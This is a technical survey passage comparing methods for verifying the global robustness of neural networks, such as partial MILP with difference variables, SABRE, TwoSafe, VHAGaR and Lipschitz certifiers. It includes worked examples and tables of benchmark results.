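Since Δp − Δq = 1.5Δv₁ − 0.5Δv₂ is at most 0.2, Δs is at most 0.25. Wang, Huang and Zhu relax the last ReLU with the range ±0.3 from the decomposition, so the bound on the output is (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275. Using the new range of ±0.25 would lower the bound to 0.25.

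| Encoding | Approximation | Bound on the output difference | Compared with exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None | 0.2 | 1 |
| Separate copies | Decomposition | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Separate copies | LP | 1.34 (recalculated) | 6.7 |
| Difference variables | Decomposition | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Difference variables | LP | 0.275 | 1.38 |

### Short sub-networks with a few exact ReLUs

The full algorithm combines both approximations and then makes some ReLUs exact again. It works forward through the layers, with a window of W layers:

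1. For a neuron in layer i, take the sub-network formed by the last W layers up to that neuron, or all i layers if i is smaller than W. (The printed algorithm uses the larger of i and W, which must be a slip for the smaller.)
2. Write two copies of this sub-network with difference variables. Its inputs can take any values within the ranges already stored for them and for their differences.
3. Compute ranges for x and Δx, then use these to compute ranges for x̂ and Δx̂.
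4. At the output, the largest possible size of the difference is the certified ε.

Each neuron therefore has four ranges, each with a minimum and a maximum, whereas partial MILP for local robustness needs only one, the range before the ReLU.

In every sub-network, the r neurons with the highest scores keep their exact ReLUs. For a neuron's value, the score is the largest gap in its triangle relaxation. For the difference relation, the score is the larger of |l| and u, because at Δx = u the relaxation allows any Δx̂ from 0 to u.

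Wang, Huang and Zhu do not explain how they combine the two scores. In the example, p scores 0.75 for its value and 0.15 for its difference. A single ranking would mostly reflect the wide value ranges, even though the LP bound on the output difference in this network comes entirely from the difference relaxations.

Encoding the difference relation exactly also takes more than one binary variable. Δx̂ depends on the mode of the ReLU in each copy, so a direct encoding needs two.

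The number of MILPs grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Each MILP's size depends on the window, and its number of binary variables depends on r, so neither grows with the network's depth.

### Results from 2022

Wang, Huang and Zhu tested the method on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory. For the small fuel-consumption networks, which have two hidden layers, they set W to 2 and δ to 0.001.

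| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Full MILP | Partial MILP | Exact ε | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | unknown | 0.0731 |

(The note to the published table swaps the labels of the Reluplex and MILP columns.)

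The full MILP was the fastest of the three on the first three networks, but not at 32 neurons. On the networks with a known exact answer, the certified ε was 13% to 40% too large.

For larger networks, the only available check was an attack, so Wang, Huang and Zhu ran PGD from every image in the dataset, looking for a nearby image that changed the output as much as possible. The exact ε must lie between the largest change PGD found and the certified value. The table gives both bounds for two of the ten outputs of each digit classifier, with δ = 2/255, W = 3 and 30 exact neurons per layer.

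| Hidden neurons | Layers | Time | Attack, two outputs | Certified, two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,416 | 3 | 4.8 h | 0.347, 0.300 | 0.578, 0.572 |
| 3,872 | 4 | 3.3 h | 0.453, 0.420 | 0.874, 0.723 |
| 5,824 | 5 | 3.5 h | 0.519, 0.407 | 1.521, 1.175 |

This was a large advance at the time: the method handled networks about 90 times as large as the one that exact methods had failed on, and every certified bound was less than three times the attack's estimate. The bounds may be closer to the true values than that ratio suggests, because the attack starts only from images in the dataset, while the definition covers every image in the domain.

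The ratio is between 1.7 and 1.9 on the two shallower networks and about 2.9 on the deepest. One likely reason is that the window covers all three layers of the first network but only three of the five in the last. The deepest network also has a smaller share of exact neurons, and the experiments do not separate these causes. Wang, Huang and Zhu report no run without exact neurons, so we cannot tell how much the selected ReLUs contributed beyond the difference variables.

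It is also hard to judge how useful the bounds are, because Wang, Huang and Zhu do not report how far one of the two scores leads the other on real images. On the deepest network, the scores can change by at most 1.521 and 1.175, so a permitted change to the image cannot reverse their order if the lead is more than the sum, 2.696. Without knowing how many digits have a lead that large, we can't tell whether the proof covers most of them or very few.

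The method must finish all its MILPs before it gives any bound on the output. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang et al., 2022), a follow-up by largely the same team, describes this as a drawback and puts the limit of the MILP method at several thousand neurons. The follow-up keeps the difference variables but replaces the MILPs with bound propagation on a GPU.

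### The cruise-control study

In the simulated cruise-control system mentioned earlier, the network takes a 24×48-pixel colour camera image and estimates the distance to the car ahead. It has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and Wang, Huang and Zhu trained it on 100,000 images. Every 100 milliseconds, a controller uses this estimate and the car's own speed to update the car's acceleration. The car is safe while the distance stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and the speed between 0.1 and 0.7, in the simulation's units.

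On unaltered images in their dataset, the network's estimate is wrong by at most 0.0730. The verifier proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The total is

0.0730 + 0.0568 = 0.1298.

The controller multiplies the distance by 0.3617, so an error of this size changes the acceleration by at most about 0.047. To find how much error the car can tolerate, Wang, Huang and Zhu computed an invariant set, a set of safe states that the car never leaves, whatever the permitted errors and the other car's speed. Such a set exists for errors up to 0.14. Since 0.1298 is below this limit, they conclude that the system is safe.

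In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with an attack on the images, the error never exceeded 0.14 at the certified disturbance of 2/255. At 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

This does not completely prove safety. Only the 0.0568 comes from verification. The 0.0730 is the worst error in a dataset, and the argument would fail if the network were wrong by more than 0.0832, which is 14% higher, on an image outside that dataset. The limits on the motion model's errors also come from simulations. The verified domain is a box with separate lower and upper limits for each pixel, so the guarantee applies only to images within those limits.

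### What solution-aware selection would need

SAS might be able to replace the simple score that Wang, Huang and Zhu use. Liao and colleagues name global properties as future work, but no study appears to have tried SAS on one, so the rest of this section is inference from the two methods' formulas.

The overall plan does not depend on the property being local. The verifier can still bound one neuron at a time, and any choice of which ReLUs to encode exactly is still sound. Tighter bounds on differences in early layers would also tighten those in later layers, as with bounds on values. A good score for choosing ReLUs could matter even more than in the local case, because a larger share of the ReLUs is unstable and a fixed number of binary variables covers a smaller share of the unstable ones.

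The example network shows how much a good choice of neuron could help. The LP bound on Δs is 0.25. If the verifier makes the difference relation exact for p, the bound falls to 0.2. Using this bound as the stored range for the last ReLU gives an output bound of 0.2, which is the exact answer. If the verifier chooses q instead, the bound on Δs stays at 0.25. The score of Wang, Huang and Zhu is 0.15 for both neurons, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

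#### The solution does not determine the modes

Applying SAS directly to this choice can give the wrong answer, even though it seems well suited to it. The LP reaches its bound of 0.25 at Δv₁ = 0.1 and Δv₂ = −0.1, where Δp = 0.05 and Δq = −0.15, and the relaxation sets Δp̂ to 0.1 and Δq̂ to −0.15. SAS would compare these relaxed values with the exact differences, which depend on p and q themselves, but the LP leaves p and q almost free. Many different first inputs v give the same bound, and the solver can return any of them.

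| First input | Exact Δp̂ | Exact Δq̂ | SAS score of p | SAS score of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| True improvement in Δs | | | 0.05 | 0 |

At (0, 0.8) both scores are correct. At (0.8, 0), q is inactive in both copies, so its exact difference is 0, but its score is 0.15. SAS would then choose q first and gain nothing. The score is still an upper limit on the improvement, but it ranks the choices poorly here.

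The modes in the LP solution are informative in a local query, but in the global query the relaxed difference depends mainly on the distance between the two inputs and hardly on their location. Adding the triangle relaxations for both copies would connect differences to values, but only weakly when the ranges are wide. The triangle for p leaves p̂ uncertain by up to 0.75, while the difference in question is at most 0.15.

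One possible fix is to compare each relaxed difference with the closest difference that a real ReLU could produce for any x, which is the closest number between 0 and Δx. At either input, this gives scores of 0.05 for p and 0 for q, which equal the true improvements. But it assumes that each ReLU can be in its most favourable mode. With several exact ReLUs, a single pair of inputs has to produce all the modes at once, and this score would ignore conflicts between those modes.

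#### Errors in both directions

In the local case, SAS immediately rules out ReLUs just before the target if their weights have the wrong sign. But for global robustness, a relaxed difference can be too large or too small, so a ReLU with either sign of weight can loosen the bound.

The formula for ReLUs two layers before the target would also change. In the local version, SAS improves on GS mainly by using the modes of the later ReLUs. A relaxed difference with a symmetric range follows one of two lines, both with slope 1/2, so it passes on half of every change regardless of the modes. SAS would therefore lose much of its advantage unless the LP connects the differences more closely to the values. The nearest existing alternative is the score Fukuda and colleagues use to choose splits, which they derive from the dual of an LP with constraints on both copies and on their differences.

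#### The cost of each selection

Each exact difference takes two binary variables, so a limit of 24 binary variables covers 12 ReLUs instead of 24. The solver can rule out some combinations quickly, because the copies can be in different modes only when x is close to 0. Even so, the numbers of opened ReLUs that Liao and colleagues chose for digit classifiers are unlikely to suit a global query.

The verifier would also have to choose a set of ReLUs to encode exactly for each bound on a value and each bound on a difference, and the best sets might not overlap. A ReLU with a wide range can matter a lot for a later neuron's value but very little for the difference in that value between the copies of the network.

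Each MILP would probably also take longer to solve, because solver calls became much slower in the local tests when ε was larger, and ranges over a whole domain are wider still. Including all earlier layers in every MILP, as Liao and colleagues do, would be difficult with two copies of a deep network. If the MILPs used short windows instead, SAS could not score ReLUs outside the window.

The fuel-consumption networks would be an easy first test, because the exact ε is known for four of them. Running a verifier with each score and the same number of binary variables would show how much of the 13% to 40% error remains under each.

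## Other ways to verify global robustness

Other groups have already verified global robustness in several ways, mostly by splitting cases. Liao and colleagues expect global properties to produce too many branches for BaB, which would leave few alternatives to partial MILP.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

SABRE, the verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, has two forerunners. RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh introduced in 2024, propagates bounds and never splits. For each neuron, it computes a range in both copies of the network and a range for the difference, using the same relaxation of differences as Wang, Huang and Zhu. It tightens the range for the difference where the modes are known. For example, if a neuron is inactive in both copies, the difference after its ReLU must be 0.

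RABBit, by Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), adds branch-and-bound and splits one ReLU in one copy of the network at a time. It checks whether a single perturbation can fool the network on every input in a fixed set, which is a different property from global robustness.

SABRE runs RaVeN first. If RaVeN finds no proof, SABRE chooses a neuron and splits on the sign of Δx, the difference in the neuron's value before its ReLU. In each case, the possible differences lie in one of two triangles, so the LP can use that triangle instead of the larger region that encloses both. SABRE solves LPs to bound the output difference in each case and keeps splitting until every case is proved or time runs out.

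On the two-input network from the previous section, the LP with difference variables gave a bound of 0.275. After one such split, on the sign of Δp, the largest possible Δs is 0.2 in one case and 0.15 in the other. If the verifier then updates the stored range of Δs, the bound on the output difference drops to 0.2, which is exact.

Fukuda and colleagues give a less convincing example. On their small network, splitting one ReLU in one copy gives the range [−0.15, 0.15] for the output difference, while splitting on the same neuron's difference gives [−0.067, 0.15]. The second range is 28% narrower, but its upper end is still 0.15, so this split alone would not prove a smaller limit on how much the output can change. Swapping the two inputs reverses every sign, so the narrower range probably belongs to one case of the split and its mirror image to the other.

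#### Choosing the difference to split

SABRE's score extends BaBSR to two copies of the network. Every LP has a dual, a second optimization problem whose feasible solutions bound the optimal value of the first. The dual bound is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so SABRE can estimate the effect of splitting a neuron by recalculating only that neuron's terms, which takes constant time.

In the simplest case, Δx has the range [−u, u] and the split does not settle the mode of either copy. The estimate then reduces to

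(u/2)·|λ|,

where λ is the neuron's estimated influence on the output difference, computed backwards as in GS. The factor u/2 is the largest error of the difference relaxation at Δx = 0. The absolute value appears because a relaxed difference can be wrong in either direction.

On the two-input network, this estimate has the same weakness as Wang, Huang and Zhu's score, because it is equal for p and q although only a split on p improves the bound. SABRE already solves LPs for every case, so a score based on the LP solutions would need no extra LP, but Fukuda and colleagues compare their score only with random choice.

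#### Why SABRE is incomplete

Splitting a ReLU in one copy makes it linear, but splitting on the difference between the copies does not, because the difference after the ReLU can still be anything between 0 and Δx.

A network with one input v in [−1, 1] shows the consequence. Let its output be

y = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 0.05),

which is 0 for negative v, rises to 0.05 and then stays there. No two inputs give outputs more than 0.05 apart. For δ = 0.1, however, the LP allows the first ReLU's output to rise by 0.1 while the second one's stays the same, so its bound is 0.1. Both neurons have the same difference before their ReLUs, so one split fixes both signs, and the bound is still 0.1. Splitting the individual ReLUs in both copies would make every case linear and give the exact 0.05.

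Fukuda and colleagues accept this because a difficult problem usually has more differences than SABRE can split before time runs out. They leave combining both kinds of split to future work. Until then, a SABRE timeout could mean either that the search needed more time or that no number of splits would have been enough.

#### Results on 817 problems

The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved and how many more each kind of split solved. The last column covers two versions of BaB that split individual ReLUs. One of them uses essentially RABBit's strategy, since RABBit itself cannot run on this property.

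| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by random difference splits | Added by individual splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 44 | 9–12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 44 | 23–27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 11 | 6–8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 8 | 28–31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 9 | 23–24 |

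SABRE solved 204 problems beyond the 115 that RaVeN solved, and 498 remained unsolved. On ACAS Xu and the fully connected digit classifier, even random splits on differences solved many more problems than scored splits on individual ReLUs, so the kind of split mattered more than the score. On the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, random splits on differences solved far fewer problems than scored splits of either kind, so SABRE depended heavily on its score there.

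These results show that BaB can make progress on two free inputs, although the image domains were small. They may also understate what BaB can do. On the convolutional digit classifier, SABRE averaged 26 cases per solved problem, at about 15 seconds per case. The baselines did not include α,β-CROWN, which bounds hundreds of cases at once on a GPU.

### Sets that represent two runs

Athavale and colleagues verify confidence-based global robustness with a tool called TwoSafe, which represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus generators, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. For example, 0.5 + 0.5e with e in [−1, 1] represents the interval [0, 1]. When neurons share a variable, the zonotope captures part of the relationship between them. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, but each unstable ReLU adds a new variable for its approximation error.

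TwoSafe propagates three zonotopes through the network, one for each run and one for the difference between them. The third can bound the difference more tightly than subtracting the first two. For example, suppose both runs receive the same input and a neuron's value x has the range [−1, 1]. Each run's zonotope represents the ReLU's output as x/2 + 1/4 + e/4, with a separate error variable e. Subtracting these expressions allows a difference of up to 0.5 in either direction. The difference zonotope starts at 0 and stays at 0, which is the true difference.

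The input encoding also has to link the runs. If both used the same variables, they would always receive the same input, and the proof would miss every real perturbation. With entirely separate variables, the inputs could be far apart. For an input in [0, 1] and δ = 0.1, TwoSafe uses

v = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂, v′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃.

The shared variable e₁ sets the approximate location of both inputs, and e₂ and e₃ each move one input by up to 0.05. The inputs differ by 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃, which is at most 0.1 in size. Athavale and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that this covers exactly the permitted pairs.

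At the output, TwoSafe solves an LP for each pair of different classes to check whether one run could confidently predict the first class while the other confidently predicts the second. For a class to have confidence above τ, its logit must exceed every other class's logit by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. If no LP has a solution, the property holds.

If an LP has a solution, TwoSafe searches for a real counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the range of one variable. Splitting e₁ at 0 lets each input range over [0, 0.55] in one case and [0.45, 1] in the other. The ranges overlap so that no pair of inputs on opposite sides of the border is lost.

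#### From 15 ReLUs to 500

The earlier verifier for this property, which Athavale and colleagues use as their only baseline, gives two copies of the network to Marabou. Its published tests stopped at 15 ReLUs. The next table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours. The lowest threshold tested was 0.6.

| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | δ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
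|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admissions | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| Particle classification | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The baseline verified only the law school network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples, because its approximation of softmax becomes less accurate with more classes.

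Network size again predicts difficulty poorly. The largest network needed no splits for any of its proofs, perhaps because its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which makes some verification problems easier. On ACAS Xu, the symmetric proof took 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6. The search can therefore still need many cases with zonotopes, but it finishes here because each case takes only about 0.04 seconds.

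The ACAS Xu result also covers only a restricted part of the input space, with three of the five inputs confined to narrow ranges. Athavale and colleagues found no input in that domain that reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee may not apply to any input. They did find such inputs for the other networks.

### A full MILP with links between the copies

VHAGaR, the verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, computes the minimal globally robust bound, the smallest lead above which a perturbation cannot change the class. It does this by searching for the largest lead that a perturbation can still overcome, because a MILP solver cannot directly handle the requirement that every input with a given lead is safe. The largest lead that can be overcome differs from the minimal bound only by the computer's numerical precision.

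As the solver runs, it raises a lower bound on the required lead by finding successful perturbations, and lowers an upper bound using the relaxation. If the user stops the solver early, every input whose lead exceeds the upper bound is still proved safe. VHAGaR is exact if the solver finishes, and it has two ways of reducing the computation added by encoding two copies of the network.

#### Dependencies between the copies

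Some perturbations determine how a neuron's value in one copy relates to its value in the other. In one of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's examples, the perturbation blackens the top-left pixel of a 4×4 image. The first layer has four ReLUs, each connected to a different 2×2 block of pixels. Three of these blocks don't change, so each of their ReLUs has the same value and mode in both copies, and the two copies can share a binary variable.

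The fourth ReLU has a positive weight from the blackened pixel, so its value cannot rise. If it is inactive in the original copy, it must also be inactive in the perturbed one, which rules out one of its four combinations of modes. The direction of change is also known for both ReLUs in the next layer, which rules out one combination for each. For six ReLUs in two copies, the number of combinations falls from 2¹² = 4,096 to 2³ × 3³ = 216.

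This saving depends on the perturbation. Blackening a few pixels leaves many neurons in the first layers unchanged, but if every pixel can change by up to δ, few neurons are certain to stay the same. VHAGaR can also solve extra optimization problems to find relations that follow from the network itself, though solving them takes time.

#### Attacks that choose their own inputs

VHAGaR's attack adjusts both the images and the perturbation, whereas an ordinary attack starts from one image and searches only for a harmful perturbation. VHAGaR starts with a set of inputs from the chosen class that have a wide range of leads, then uses gradients to raise each lead while keeping a perturbation that changes the class. The largest lead it finds gives the solver a lower bound. If a ReLU has the same mode in most of the successful examples, VHAGaR suggests that mode to the solver as a starting value.

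On a convolutional digit classifier with 540 neurons and a blackened patch, the plain MILP still had a wide gap between its bounds after ten minutes. With both additions, the bounds met within 72 seconds. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report an average gap of 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou over all their tests, with a three-hour limit. The additions made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster than the plain MILP.

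These gains, like the results of SABRE and TwoSafe, support exploiting the relationship between the copies. They do not show that the exact encoding scales to large networks, because it still needs a binary variable for every ReLU not yet fixed as active or inactive.

### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate needs no case splits. The simplest way to calculate a global Lipschitz bound is to multiply the operator norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the norms bounds the distance between two outputs relative to the distance between their inputs. These calculations usually use straight-line (ℓ₂) distance.

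On the two-input network, the norms are about 1.12 and 1.41, and their product is 1.58. Inputs that differ by 0.1 in each coordinate are 0.141 apart, so the output can change by at most 0.224. The true maximum is 0.2, and the LP with difference variables gave 0.275, so the product of norms gives a tighter bound than the LP here.

It does much worse on y = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 0.05). Both norms are √2, so the product is 2 and the bound for δ = 0.1 is 0.2, four times the exact 0.05. The calculation omits the biases and ignores that the two ReLUs cancel for large v. It also assumes that every layer stretches the change by the maximum amount, although a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. These errors multiply with depth, so if the calculation overestimates the change by a factor of 2 at each of eight layers, the final bound is 256 times too large.

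#### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. For every pair of classes, the certifier first computes a bound L on how quickly the difference between their scores can change. For each new output, it then checks whether the top class leads every other class by more than δL. The largest δL for a class is thus an upper bound on the lead that VHAGaR is designed to compute exactly, for perturbations measured in ℓ₂ distance.

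The proof covers the program itself because earlier software was unsound. Tobler and colleagues found errors in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which barely changes the network's behaviour. The certifier then reported 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The old certifier also estimates norms with a method that approaches the true value from below, so it can underestimate L even without a programming error. The new certifier's method approaches it from above.

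Certifying an output is much faster, taking about 8 milliseconds whatever the size of the network. The bounds need to be computed only once, which took 20 minutes for a classifier of clothing images with 1,664 hidden neurons and hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

| Task | Hidden neurons | ℓ₂ distance | Accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% |
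| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% |

On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the certifier accepted 95.74% of the test outputs at an ℓ₂ distance of 0.3. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust, so loose bounds led the certifier to reject few robust outputs, at most 1.72% of the total. For 784 pixels, this distance includes every change of up to 0.3/28 = 0.0107 per pixel, or about 2.7/255, which is slightly more than the 2/255 in Wang, Huang and Zhu's tests on digit classifiers.

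This tightness depends on training. Tobler and colleagues trained all three networks with Leino and colleagues' method, which uses the Lipschitz bounds in the training objective, so the results do not show how well the certifier would work on an ordinary network. The certifier also requires networks without biases. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of images correctly, about 30 percentage points below the best networks trained for global robustness.

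### Comparing the methods

| Method | Property proved | Complete | Largest network tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial MILP with difference variables | Limit on change in a score | No | 5,824 neurons | 3.5 hours |
| SABRE | Limit on change in an output | No | 9,518 neurons | Limit of 10 minutes |
| TwoSafe | Same class above a confidence threshold | Not claimed | 500 ReLUs | 0.7 seconds to 1.9 hours |
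| VHAGaR | Smallest safe lead | Yes, given enough time | About 1,000 neurons | Limit of 3 hours |
| Lipschitz certifier | Same class above a lead of δL | No | 1,664 neurons | 20 minutes, then 8 ms per output |

The network size for VHAGaR is an estimate, based on Tobler and colleagues' statement that their digit classifier, with 1,024 hidden neurons, is comparable to those that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen used.

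These methods cannot be ranked by the size of the networks they were tested on. SABRE checked the robustness of its 9,518-neuron network only on a small box around one image, where many ReLUs are stable. Wang, Huang and Zhu checked theirs over a whole image domain. The Lipschitz certifier covers every possible input, but only on networks trained for it. SABRE and TwoSafe were both tested on ACAS Xu, but their results are not directly comparable because the properties and domains differ. SABRE used an input distance of 0.1, while TwoSafe used 0.001.

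These results contradict the claim that global properties lie beyond BaB, if that claim means case splitting cannot help. SABRE and TwoSafe both prove more by splitting, and VHAGaR's MILP solver also branches internally. It is more plausible that splitting individual ReLUs in two loosely connected copies often works poorly, although it did better than SABRE on CIFAR-10. For ordinary networks of several thousand neurons over a whole image domain, none of the four alternatives has a published result here that matches Wang, Huang and Zhu's.

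None of the four studies tests partial MILP with selected ReLUs as a baseline. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's plain MILP comes closest, but it encodes every unstable ReLU exactly. Fukuda and colleagues use Wang, Huang and Zhu's relaxation of differences but do not run Wang, Huang and Zhu's verifier. Both verifiers prove the same property, so testing them on the same networks and domains would show whether encoding a few ReLUs exactly per neuron achieves more than searching over the signs of differences.
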